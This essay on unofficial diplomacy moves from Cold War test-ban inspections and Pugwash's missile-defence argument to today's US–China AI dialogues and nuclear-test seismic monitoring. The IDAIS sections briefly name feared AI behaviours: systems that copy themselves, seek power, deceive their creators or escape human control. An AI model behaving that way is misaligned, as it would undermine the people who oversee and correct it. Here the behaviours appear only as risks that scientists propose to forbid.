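In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) denied ever suggesting three inspections. By his account, when Kuznetsov asked in late October whether two or three would be enough, he answered "emphatically no", but added that the Soviet side would find the Americans reasonable if it accepted inspection in principle. At their next meeting, Kuznetsov reminded him that he had spoken of a "small" number, and Dean explained that he meant something nearer eight or ten. Dean wrote this account after Kuznetsov had accused him at the disarmament conference in Geneva, so he had a motive to remember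 being clear. Even in his version, though, he did not explain what he meant by "small" until the second meeting.

Another remark may have done more to mislead Moscow. On a visit to the Soviet Union, Cousins spoke to Yuri Zhukov, a Soviet journalist whom Khrushchev had asked him to see. Zhukov said Wiesner had told him that Washington would require only two or three inspections. The evidence for this is thin. *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* is the US secretary of state's record of what Cousins said Zhukov had told him about Wiesner. Wiesner might have been guessing at a compromise, or Zhukov might have mistaken a question for an offer.

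Moscow had apparently made a similar mistake that September, taking a private remark for an official concession. Khrushchev's letter of 28 September suggested that Soviet leaders had misread a private conversation between Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, and the Soviet ambassador. According to *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, in Naftali and Zelikow's edition of White House recordings, they seem to have thought that Washington would accept a long moratorium on underground tests.

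Kennedy's correction damaged the trust that the talks were supposed to build. Zhukov told Cousins that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked", and that Khrushchev had to show results from his policy of seeking agreement with the West. Soviet leaders would have had difficulty telling whether the United States had never offered three inspections or had offered three and then raised the number, because in either case it would now be asking for eight to ten. Officials who were sure they had heard "three" naturally suspected a trick.

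Washington used another unofficial contact to repair the damage. According to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, Kennedy spent 80 minutes with Cousins on 12 March 1963 and asked him to assure Khrushchev that the United States genuinely wanted a test ban. In April, Cousins found Khrushchev still angry and suspicious, above all about the number of inspections.

By June the two sides were stuck, with the Soviet Union offering three inspections a year and the United States asking for seven. Wiesner pointed out to Kennedy that almost three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in two small, remote areas, the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, where inspectors would see few military secrets. He suggested a five-year quota of 15 inspections for the whole Soviet Union and another 10 for the Kuriles. The United States could use at most four of the first quota and three of the second in any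 one year. This would have kept Khrushchev's average of three a year for the country as a whole and let the Americans carry out seven in a year when they needed them.

The two governments gave up on a complete ban that summer. In an interview for the television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), Wiesner remembered that this was "a real sadness" for Kennedy, since the treaty they signed instead reduced fallout but did nothing to stop the arms race. The misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the complete ban failed. Khrushchev wrote in January that he still considered inspection unnecessary and had agreed to it only for the sake of a deal. Wiesner was not sure that the Soviet Union wanted a test ban at that point, or that Khrushchev was free to accept more than three inspections. But the dispute over the number of inspections had become one about honesty, which made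 a compromise such as Wiesner's harder to reach.

### The argument against missile defence

The second idea took longer to reach the Soviet leadership and had a larger effect. In the 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to destroy incoming warheads. A number of American scientists and strategists came to believe that such a defence would make both countries less safe. A simplified example can show their reasoning.

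Suppose states A and B each have 200 single-warhead missiles, and that a surprise attack would destroy three quarters of the victim's missiles on the ground. If A strikes first, B still has 50 missiles to fire back, which is enough to deter A. Now suppose A builds interceptors that can stop 60 warheads. If B attacked first with all its missiles, 140 warheads would still get through. But if A strikes first, its interceptors can stop all 50 of B's remaining missiles. In a crisis, A is then tempted to attack, and B, knowing this, is tempted to attack before A does.

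B can restore its deterrent by building more missiles. For 50 to get past A's 60 interceptors, 110 must survive a first strike, so B must start with 440. A's interceptors have led B to more than double its arsenal, and A may well respond with more missiles of its own. The argument is an example of the security dilemma.

Soviet officials did not at first accept that missile defences would encourage first strikes, because their military already planned to strike first if it saw an American attack coming. When President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limits on missile defences in 1967, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, objected that offensive weapons were the real danger. Yet five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It let each of them defend only its capital and one field of long-range missiles, and in 1974 they cut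 this to a single site each. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives much of the credit for this change to an American epistemic community, a network of experts who share methods and beliefs about cause and effect and who advise governments. No leader had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders' expectations of one depended heavily on theories, which these experts supplied. In Adler's account, the experts worked out the idea of arms control inside the United States, American politicians adopted parts of it, and it then spread to the Soviet Union and into the treaty. Adler describes several factions of experts who disagreed on some points but had enough common ground to stand together against their opponents.

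Adler's article explains better than a count of missiles why the superpowers pursued arms control at all. But it was published when Soviet archives were only beginning to open, so its evidence is stronger for where the ideas came from than for how Soviet leaders received them.

Evangelista (1999), in *Unarmed forces*, studied the Soviet side, using Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers from both camps. His best evidence is about the scientists. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year, after several informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who had met him before and after thought the meetings had changed his mind.

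Soviet scientists could have read the same argument in American journals, but the journals discussed it mainly in terms of American interests. In person, the Americans could explain why limits would also suit the Soviet Union, answer objections, and return to the subject months later. Their Soviet colleagues had also come to know them well enough to believe they were sincere. It must have helped that the Americans were arguing against a weapon their own government was developing, which a propagandist for that government would be unlikely to do.

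This trust seems to have stayed among the scientists. There is no sign that the two governments used Pugwash to tell each other about their missile defence plans, or that officials in Moscow and Washington trusted each other more because scientists did. Pugwash appears to have worked by giving some well-connected Soviet citizens an argument to use at home, one that would have appealed to a Soviet leader who thought the Americans entirely untrustworthy.

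The evidence that the scientists influenced Soviet leaders is weaker. Evangelista shows that the scientists had access to decision-makers, and that Soviet leaders later used the scientists' reasoning, both in public and in private messages to the Americans. But he has very little direct evidence of what the scientists told them. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy's notes of a conversation with him, records that he had worked in the Soviet archives but found "not as much there as one might hope". Soviet decisions on arms control were so secret that the lack of documents does not prove the scientists had no influence, but it does mean that his case rests largely on timing and opportunity.

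### Objections to crediting Pugwash

According to the publisher's summary of Evangelista's book, many observers think the scientists made no real difference. One reason for doubt is that the Soviet participants were under instructions, which limited what Western scientists could learn from them about Soviet intentions. But these delegates could still take foreign arguments home, and Moscow expected them to report what they heard. The government had also loosened its control by the mid-1960s. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a military official in the same delegation argued against them, and the political leadership learned of the disagreement.

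Governments also used the talks for propaganda. In the early years Soviet leaders hoped that Pugwash would promote their foreign policy, and Khrushchev treated the signatures on the black-box statement as though they committed the US government. But because Soviet leaders wanted to exploit the conferences, they followed them closely, which exposed officials to ideas they might otherwise have ignored. In December 1967, Soviet officials even sat in on a meeting of a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

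Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* argues that the West influenced the East more than the reverse. Soviet citizens could not form an independent peace movement, but the leadership listened to some Soviet scientists, at least while they remained in favour. In the West, scientists had less political power and popular movements had more. The magazine is sympathetic to the peace movement, but its claim fits the history of the missile defence argument, which American scientists had developed before they took it to Pugwash.

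It is harder to answer the objection that Soviet leaders would have reached the same view on their own. Some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash turned against missile defence by thinking about it themselves and reading American work. Evangelista replies that these people were unusually independent. But American officials also made the argument directly to Soviet leaders, before and during the negotiations. Soviet leaders might have adopted American language only to show that they were ready to bargain. They also badly wanted an arms control agreement, and Soviet interceptors had performed poorly.

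Whether the scientists' argument explains the Soviet decision depends largely on what the leaders' technical advisers thought of the interceptors. If all the advisers had concluded that an effective defence was impossible, the Soviet Union would have given up very little by accepting a ban, and its leaders could have signed without caring whether missile defence was destabilising. If some advisers were still optimistic, as Evangelista believes, the leaders gave up something they thought might work, and the scientists' argument is the best available explanation for why they signed. There is not enough surviving evidence to tell which was true.

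It is therefore reasonable to credit Pugwash with spreading the argument among Soviet scientists sooner than reading alone would have, but the case that it brought about the treaty is weaker. If Pugwash did tip the decision, Soviet leaders already had other reasons to agree. A similar argument might have failed against a weapon the Soviet military considered essential.

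## Unofficial talks on AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the AI forum most similar to Pugwash. Well-known scientists from rival countries meet for a few days to discuss how to prevent a catastrophe. They say more in public than Pugwash participants did, and they publish a signed statement after each meeting.

### Five meetings of scientists

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They are Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the research organisation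 FAR.AI, runs the meetings.

| Meeting | Date | Main danger | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Misuse by terrorists; loss of human control | Registration and audits of advanced models |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Systems that copy themselves, seek power or deceive | Red lines that no system may cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | Developers crossing the red lines; a sudden emergency | Safety authorities that work together across borders |
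| Shanghai | July 2025 | Systems with aims their developers did not intend | International cooperation |
| London | April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups | Joint prevention by states |

At the first meeting, IDAIS (2023) called for compulsory registration of advanced models, outside audits, and procedures for immediately shutting down unsafe systems. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records the signatories' fears that AI might soon help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction and that later systems might escape human control. The signatories were vaguer about relations between states, asking only for some kind of international coordination process.

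In Beijing the group drew up IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, "unduly" increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The statement also rules out systems that carry out cyberattacks or deceive their creators. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed alongside Bengio, Russell and Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. Some of these lines would be hard to apply. A regulator could test whether a model copies itself to another server when it gets the chance, but "unduly" leaves open how much power is too much.

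On the second day, the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to FAR.AI's own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Hosts seldom criticize the proposals of eminent guests, so this is weak evidence of what the officials thought.

In Venice, the scientists turned to enforcement. IT-Online's *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (2024) describes proposals under which a company that builds a model above an agreed level of capability would register it with the safety authority in its country. Before releasing the model, the company would have to present strong evidence that it was safe, which independent auditors would check. Safety authorities in different countries would also agree on how to report incidents and what to do in an emergency. According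 to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an international body would coordinate these authorities, and states could in time make access to their markets depend on compliance. Each state would still have to trust other countries' authorities about what companies there had built, so the scientists also asked governments and philanthropists to fund research on verifying such claims.

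According to IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was among those who joined the scientists on the second day in Venice. A year later, she and more than 200 others, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Many of them had also signed a 2024 statement with much the same prohibitions as the Beijing one, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The idea had gained wider support, but the politicians Transformer names had all left office, and the new call did not specify what the red lines should be.

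The Shanghai meeting dealt with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Hinton and 20 other experts signed the statement, according to Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025).

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to a Chinese-language notice, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). Its signatories warned that within a year, groups with very little technical skill could carry out some cyberattacks previously possible only for states. They expected biological misuse to follow soon after. They asked states to treat both as common threats, protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and improve their ability to test them.

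The London requests need less trust than the Beijing ones. If Washington and Beijing banned self-improving systems, each would have to restrain its own leading companies and trust the other to do the same. A state that protects its power stations against hackers benefits whatever its rival does. The benefit of safeguards on models depends partly on the rival, because a terrorist who can't get help from American models could try a Chinese one.

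A government can learn a little from the signatures. Founders Pledge thinks Chinese participants in unofficial talks inevitably attend with the Communist Party's permission. If so, Yao's signature on a text that would restrict Chinese laboratories suggests that the authorities at least tolerated it, though they could have done so while intending to ignore the text.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

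The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held a dialogue since 2019 that focuses more on war between states than on runaway AI. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, is a leading figure on the Chinese side. The American participants include Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who both worked in the Obama White House.

Participants in unofficial talks try to explore questions before either government has fully worked out its position. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman tells Hass that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies and need outsiders to suggest directions they might not think of. Governments keep "total deniability", so they can adopt an idea or disown it.

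Founders Pledge reports that the dialogue helped the two sides reach a common understanding of terms such as "autonomy". Without one, two states could agree to ban autonomous weapons and then ban different ones. Suppose one state calls a drone autonomous if it chooses its own targets after launch, and the other calls it autonomous only if nobody can recall it. If the second state kept building recallable drones that choose their own targets, the first would conclude that it was cheating. Shared definitions can prevent this kind of false alarm even between states that do not trust each other at all. Founders Pledge says only that the work "may influence" official talks.

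Edelman says that the two governments do not trust each other on AI and that the dialogue rests on mutual interest. Both governments fear an unintended war, and both worry that terrorists or criminals will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Hass describes progress as "jagged", because some meetings seem to achieve nothing while others bring sudden advances.

Xiao gave trust more prominence in *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a CISS podcast she hosted. Its introduction refers to "insufficient mutual trust" and suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk. Her guests, including an Alibaba researcher, discussed whether dialogue makes policy more predictable, which would be useful even if relations did not improve.

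Seven years of meetings show that both sides think the dialogue is worth their time. They are weaker evidence that both want restraint, since either side might keep coming mainly to find out what the other is doing.

### Smaller dialogues

The US–China talks that INHR helps to run cover a narrower subject, AI and biology. The American participants have included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once headed the Pentagon's AI centre. Privacy is useful here because a detailed public discussion of how AI could help make a pathogen might help an attacker. Public statements tend to stay general. For example, *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life* (2025), from the American non-profit NTI, warns that AI tools could make it possible to design pathogens more dangerous than any in nature, perhaps within a few years if nobody develops adequate guardrails.

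Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have a separate channel for lawyers. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that its participants could compare how each country registers powerful models. The paper also counts Henry Kissinger's conversations with Xi Jinping in 2023 as unofficial diplomacy on AI. Kissinger, a former secretary of state, urged high-level cooperation on AI risks. He could reach Xi directly, which few conference participants can, but he died that November and left no standing forum.

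### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects that such talks could usefully take up. In April 2024 they collected 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and extracted 430 passages in the original languages. They labelled each passage with the risk or the method of governance it discussed. Two of the researchers then separately graded how much the two countries' documents overlapped on each subject, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often they had agreed, so it is hard to know how much the grades depend on who gave them.

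The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its domestic audience. This was sensible because a rule that Beijing imposes on Chinese companies costs them money, so it is probably better evidence of Chinese concerns than an assurance to foreigners.

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency for users; unreliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting interested groups |
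| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Agreement was strongest on ordinary product safety and weaker on the dangers that worry IDAIS participants. In 2024, a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. A state-linked Chinese think tank tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it classified the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials instead asked how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find on the internet. The two approaches can produce different results for the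 same model, because a model that refuses to name a banned chemical might pass a content test and still give an attacker useful help in other ways.

The study found only some Chinese concern about systems that copy themselves or evade human control, although the Chinese scientists in Beijing had just signed a statement that listed self-copying among its red lines. The scientists seem to have gone further than their government's published policy, so an American official who mistook their views for the government's would have been misled.

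The American half of the comparison dated quickly. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The paper also warns that dialogue may not be most valuable where the two sides already agree. If both governments agree that AI should be reliable, they will learn little about each other from a meeting on reliability. They could learn more from a meeting on how each side tests for dangerous capabilities, a subject the paper recommends for official talks.

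### Seven ways to influence governments

Much of the writing on these talks comes from people who run or fund them. In their guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) called such meetings a promising way to reduce large-scale risks. Heide now heads the Safe AI Forum, where Siddiqui also works. Founders Pledge helped to fund the Brookings dialogue and the talks on AI and biology, and it recommends funding FAR.AI for its support of IDAIS. Founders Pledge also describes seven ways unofficial talks could work, which it says it has only partly validated.

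Among the uses of unofficial talks, exchanging information has the clearest AI examples, including the work on "autonomy". The most useful information may come out between sessions, because Chinese participants often read prepared statements in formal meetings and speak more freely afterwards. Edelman thinks it is important that people in Beijing now say technology is moving too fast for their government to keep up. A government that wants to look in control has little reason to spread that message, so the message is more believable than a claim of good intentions.

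Unofficial experts can also solve problems that diplomats lack the time or knowledge to solve. Founders Pledge calls this a "diplomatic subsidy", and its main example is Pugwash's work on seismic stations. The Venice proposals are an attempt to do the same for AI. They are incomplete, since the scientists said that methods of verification still had to be developed.

The talks might train people who later enter government. Some of the Israelis and Palestinians who attended the psychologist Herbert Kelman's private workshops in the 1970s and 1980s became official negotiators. Founders Pledge expects similar demand for people who understand both AI governance and US–China relations, but it names nobody who has gone from an AI dialogue into government. Hass and Edelman went from government into AI dialogues.

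Unofficial talks can support official ones through a "trial balloon". An official asks an unofficial participant to mention an idea, sees how the other side reacts, and raises it formally only if the reaction is good. Founders Pledge heard of this practice in an interview but gives no AI example. Brookings said in 2024 that its dialogue would continue alongside the new official talks on AI. Yet after five years of unofficial meetings, the two sides arrived at the one official meeting of the Biden years with different expectations of the agenda, which is why Hass calls it "shambolic".

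In a statistical analysis, the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt found that official mediation of conflicts was about 1.2 times as effective when combined with unofficial efforts. Founders Pledge considers this weak evidence, partly because unofficial mediators may choose the disputes that are easiest to settle.

Unofficial talks can continue through political change. The Brookings dialogue, for example, began in Trump's first term and continued into his second. If an administration loses interest in official talks, officials who leave with the next election can join the unofficial ones and continue the work. This works less well if the unofficial participants all come from one political camp. Founders Pledge sees a slight liberal bias in some dialogues and suggests inviting more people from the right, whom a Republican administration would be more likely to listen to.

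Founders Pledge thinks the strongest argument for unofficial talks is that they draw leaders' attention to dangers. In a centralised state, a few well-connected scientists may be able to persuade a leader who can overrule everyone else, as Evangelista argued about the Soviet Union, though Founders Pledge admits that it does not know how far lessons from the Soviet Union apply to China. The obvious AI example is the Beijing red lines, which the scientists took straight to Chinese officials, but how much this achieved is unclear. A delegation with nothing to say about AI misuse, facing another that brings long reports, may also go home and start its own research. Each session costs roughly $100,000 to $300,000, which is cheap for a chance to influence two governments.

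One example of crisis contact through unofficial talks did not involve AI. In 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American official told Founders Pledge that the Chinese raised this fear in unofficial and mixed talks. The message reached the Pentagon, whose leaders called their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming. This account rests on one interview, but it describes a complete path from an unofficial meeting to an official act.

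For AI, there is only a hypothetical example of scientists using unofficial contacts to check whether another country's project is safe. In it, American intelligence sees China gathering computing power for an enormous training run, and American scientists call Chinese colleagues to ask whether the run is safe. The colleagues might not know, or the authorities might forbid them to answer. The Americans could then learn very little from their silence, because scientists on a harmless secret project would stay silent too.

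### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was only a shared statement of principle, with no means of checking it, although Siddiqui and colleagues call it an agreement. It also left a large gap, because a human would still have made the decision if a president ordered a launch based on an AI system's false report of incoming missiles. In 2026, Xiao and her guests were discussing the risks of AI in early warning and command systems.

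Unofficial talks may have contributed to the statement. By then, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had dealt with AI and national security for five years, and preventing accidental war was one of its central aims. But neither Hass and Edelman's conversation nor the outline of Xiao's podcast indicates when the dialogue first took up nuclear decisions, or whether anyone passed a proposal to a government. IDAIS is a less likely source because its red line on weapons concerned designing them, not launching them.

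The United States had already committed itself to the principle in the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review, so it did not need outsiders to suggest it. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment, and American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva that month. Unofficial talks could still have helped to persuade Beijing, or shown Washington that Beijing was open to persuasion. To establish this, a historian would need evidence such as Khrushchev's 1962 letter, which named the scientists whose idea he was passing on, or an official's account like the one of the 2020 scare.

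In July 2026, Hass asked Edelman what to say to people who doubt the value of unofficial talks. Edelman answered in general terms, and neither mentioned the nuclear statement, though this was a good opportunity to claim some credit for it. They may have been discreet, since a government that can deny any connection with a dialogue would not want the organisers to advertise one. Deniability makes officials willing to use unofficial ideas, but it also makes the influence of those ideas hard to prove. For now, it is plausible but unproven that unofficial talks contributed to the nuclear statement.

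### Who is missing

The two main series are largely conversations between China and a few Western countries. All four founders of IDAIS work in China, the United States or Canada. The AI dialogues on Founders Pledge's list of grants are all between Americans and Chinese. The list also includes talks with Russians, but those are about nuclear weapons and space. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, so a norm about human control over nuclear weapons is incomplete without it.

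Founders Pledge defends small meetings, arguing that more participants would make agreement harder and that other states often copy the policies of the most powerful ones. This argument is reasonable for talks on avoiding a war between the United States and China, but weaker for talks on the attacks that the London signatories warned about, which could hit a hospital or power grid in any country. At a UN conference in Geneva in 2026, Edelman heard from people who felt that poorer countries were "receivers, not givers" of the rules on AI. Some wanted an international agency for AI like the one for nuclear energy. He doubted that an agency could keep pace with the technology and expected US–China talks to keep their leading role.

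## Joint technical work in arms control and Antarctic science

Participants in unofficial talks on AI mostly exchange opinions and definitions. During the Cold War, by contrast, rival governments had their scientists study the same measurements, mainly to determine whether instruments could detect a secret nuclear test. The work began in 1958 and broke down within eighteen months. Scientists did not turn it into a worldwide monitoring system until 1996.

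### The Geneva Conference of Experts

In the 1950s the United States would not sign a ban on nuclear tests without a system to monitor it, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts meet before the diplomats. Khrushchev at first refused, saying that a test ban was a political matter, but agreed in May. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, Washington wanted the meeting to establish whether a treaty was feasible, while Moscow assumed that a treaty would follow once the experts had settled the details.

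The conference lasted from 1 July to 21 August. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met scientists from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania to work out how a control system could detect violations of a ban. They soon agreed about tests in the air and at sea, which give off sound waves and other signals that travel a long way. A deep underground explosion may give off only seismic waves, and the experts had data from just one such explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957. It released as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT.

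Detecting an explosion was easier than distinguishing it from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, it should first move down at some stations. The Western experts wanted clear readings of this "first motion" from five stations, and this requirement largely determined how many control posts the network would need.

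| Proposal | Control posts on land | What it was meant to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Explosions of 1 kiloton and above |
| American | About 650 | 90% of events of 1 kiloton and above |
| British, which the conference adopted | 160 to 170, plus about 10 ships | 90% of events of 5 kilotons and above |

Even the adopted network would have left between 20 (the Soviet estimate) and 100 (the American estimate) larger events unidentified each year. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites, but the experts did not settle who would send them. The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, whereas the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

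Some Western delegates left Geneva with a better opinion of Soviet intentions. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the conference by the CIA official Scoville, describes how three Western scientists worked overnight on data from more than 200 observations of nuclear tests and showed that sound waves from explosions were detectable over much shorter distances than Soviet theory predicted. The Soviet delegation accepted the result. It later accepted 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet soil, foreign observers on some flights over Soviet territory and the principle of inspection.

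Many American delegates had arrived believing that the Soviet government wanted to keep testing in secret while a ban held the West back. Every Western representative Scoville spoke to about this had changed his mind. Scoville's best evidence is that the Soviet delegates pressed for a network sensitive to 1 kiloton, since a government planning to cheat would have preferred a less sensitive one. But the concessions were only on paper, and no inspector had yet entered the Soviet Union.

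Scoville predicted that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a halt to testing rather than risk being caught violating it. In August 1961 it did so, and immediately began a series of tests that it must have been preparing for a long time. He was right that the Soviet Union would not risk secret tests, but a state that relied on the halt would still have been caught unprepared.

### New data and the "big hole"

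In October 1958, two months after the conference, the United States carried out more underground tests, the Hardtack II series. In January 1959 American diplomats told their Soviet counterparts that, based on the new data, the Geneva network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, instead of 5. James Fisk, who had led the Western scientists, told American officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from Rainier, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

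At about the same time, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, theorized that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could muffle the explosion. The surrounding rock would spring back instead of crumbling, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton bomb could look like a 1-kiloton one. An official American panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely.

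Soviet scientists asked why a country that wanted a test ban was spending money on ways to evade one. The physicist Hans Bethe, who presented the theory with Latter at a second technical meeting in late 1959, later wrote that the Russians "seemed stunned". The "big hole" implied that the Americans thought the Soviets capable of cheating on a massive scale. Bethe supported a test ban and so had no motive to exaggerate the difficulty, but this does not seem to have impressed the Soviet delegation.

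It is unclear how far the Soviet side came to accept the theory. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviets conceded the mathematics but said nobody had made the method work. Barth, whose *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* is based on the transcripts, records only that they dismissed the theory as speculation. The practical objection had some force, since by 1965 an American project to test the method with nuclear explosions had spent more than $3.2 million without starting to build its cavity.

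The second meeting also split over how to read the Hardtack data. The two delegations fitted different formulas for the seismic magnitude *M* of an explosion with a yield of *Y* kilotons:

American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, but at 1 kiloton the American one gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so this difference greatly changed how many earthquakes at least as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion a network would have to distinguish from one. The number was 25,000 a year by the American reading and only 3,000 by the final Soviet reading.

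The gap came partly from decisions about which data to trust. The Soviet scientists left out readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, because a layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves that arrive there. The effect is real, but excluding these readings also produced the result the Soviet government wanted. The Soviet side also rejected the American seismograph because it did not meet the 1958 specifications. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph met them, including the Soviet ones.

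Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. He found no sign that either group was arguing in bad faith. The data were uncertain enough for honest scientists to reach the conclusion that suited their government. The meeting ended without a joint finding, and each of the three delegations attached its own views to the report.

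The quarrel was worse because the Soviet delegation treated the 1958 report, which relied on a single explosion, almost as a contract, so revising it seemed like breaking a promise. The American revision might have caused less suspicion if the experts had agreed in 1958 on how to take new data into account. It would still have been unwelcome, since it gave opponents in Washington of a test ban a strong argument.

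### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It contains no provisions for monitoring, because each state could watch for such tests from outside the other's territory. A ban on underground tests would have required inspections. The American and Soviet governments could not agree on how many, even after Pugwash scientists suggested sealed seismic stations inside each country. At the final talks in Moscow, the Americans tried to arrange a meeting between their one seismologist, Frank Press, and his Soviet colleagues. The Soviet side replied that they were all away or otherwise unavailable.

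The American experts had been much too pessimistic. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be impossible to distinguish from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number at about zero. They had found a better test than first motion, which was to compare the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that travel through its interior. The surface waves are relatively much stronger in earthquakes than in explosions. The first studies of this kind appeared around 1963, too late for the negotiators. Richards and Zavales think that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963.

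Better data sharing might have corrected some of the errors sooner. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a 5-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Latter refused to accept this because the Soviet side had given no details to confirm it. The claim was about right, and it was an early clue that explosions in Soviet rock produce stronger signals than explosions in Nevada and are therefore easier to detect.

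Even good seismology might not have produced a complete ban. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported even the limited treaty only if the country kept up an extensive programme of underground testing. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Governments that wanted to test so often had reasons to refuse a ban besides the difficulty of monitoring it. The technical dispute probably made refusal easier to justify.

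### The Group of Scientific Experts

For more than a decade afterwards, seismologists met only occasionally at the disarmament conference in Geneva. After one meeting in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that these would achieve nothing. Rodolfo Console, an Italian seismologist who took part for many years, tells this history in a lecture (Console, 2025, in *The GSE Story*). Sweden formally proposed a standing group (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1976), and the conference set one up on 22 July 1976.

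The Group of Scientific Experts had to specify an international monitoring system without negotiating a treaty. Experts from 27 states came to at least one of its first four sessions. Romania was the only Warsaw Pact member at the first, but Soviet experts joined soon afterwards. Governments had little interest in a complete test ban at the time, according to *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a brief by VERTIC, a London organisation that promotes verification. This may have helped the scientists, because they could study how a network would work without deciding whether a particular state would soon accept it.

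The group divided data into two levels. At Level I, each station sent a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength. At Level II, a station sent the full recording of an event when another state asked for it. Level I data were compact enough to send by telex over the World Meteorological Organization's weather network. However, other states had to rely on each station's analysts to report every signal at Level I, while full recordings let them do the analysis themselves.

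The group tried out its system in three worldwide trials, using mainly natural earthquakes.

- In 1984 the participating states exchanged Level I data over the weather network.
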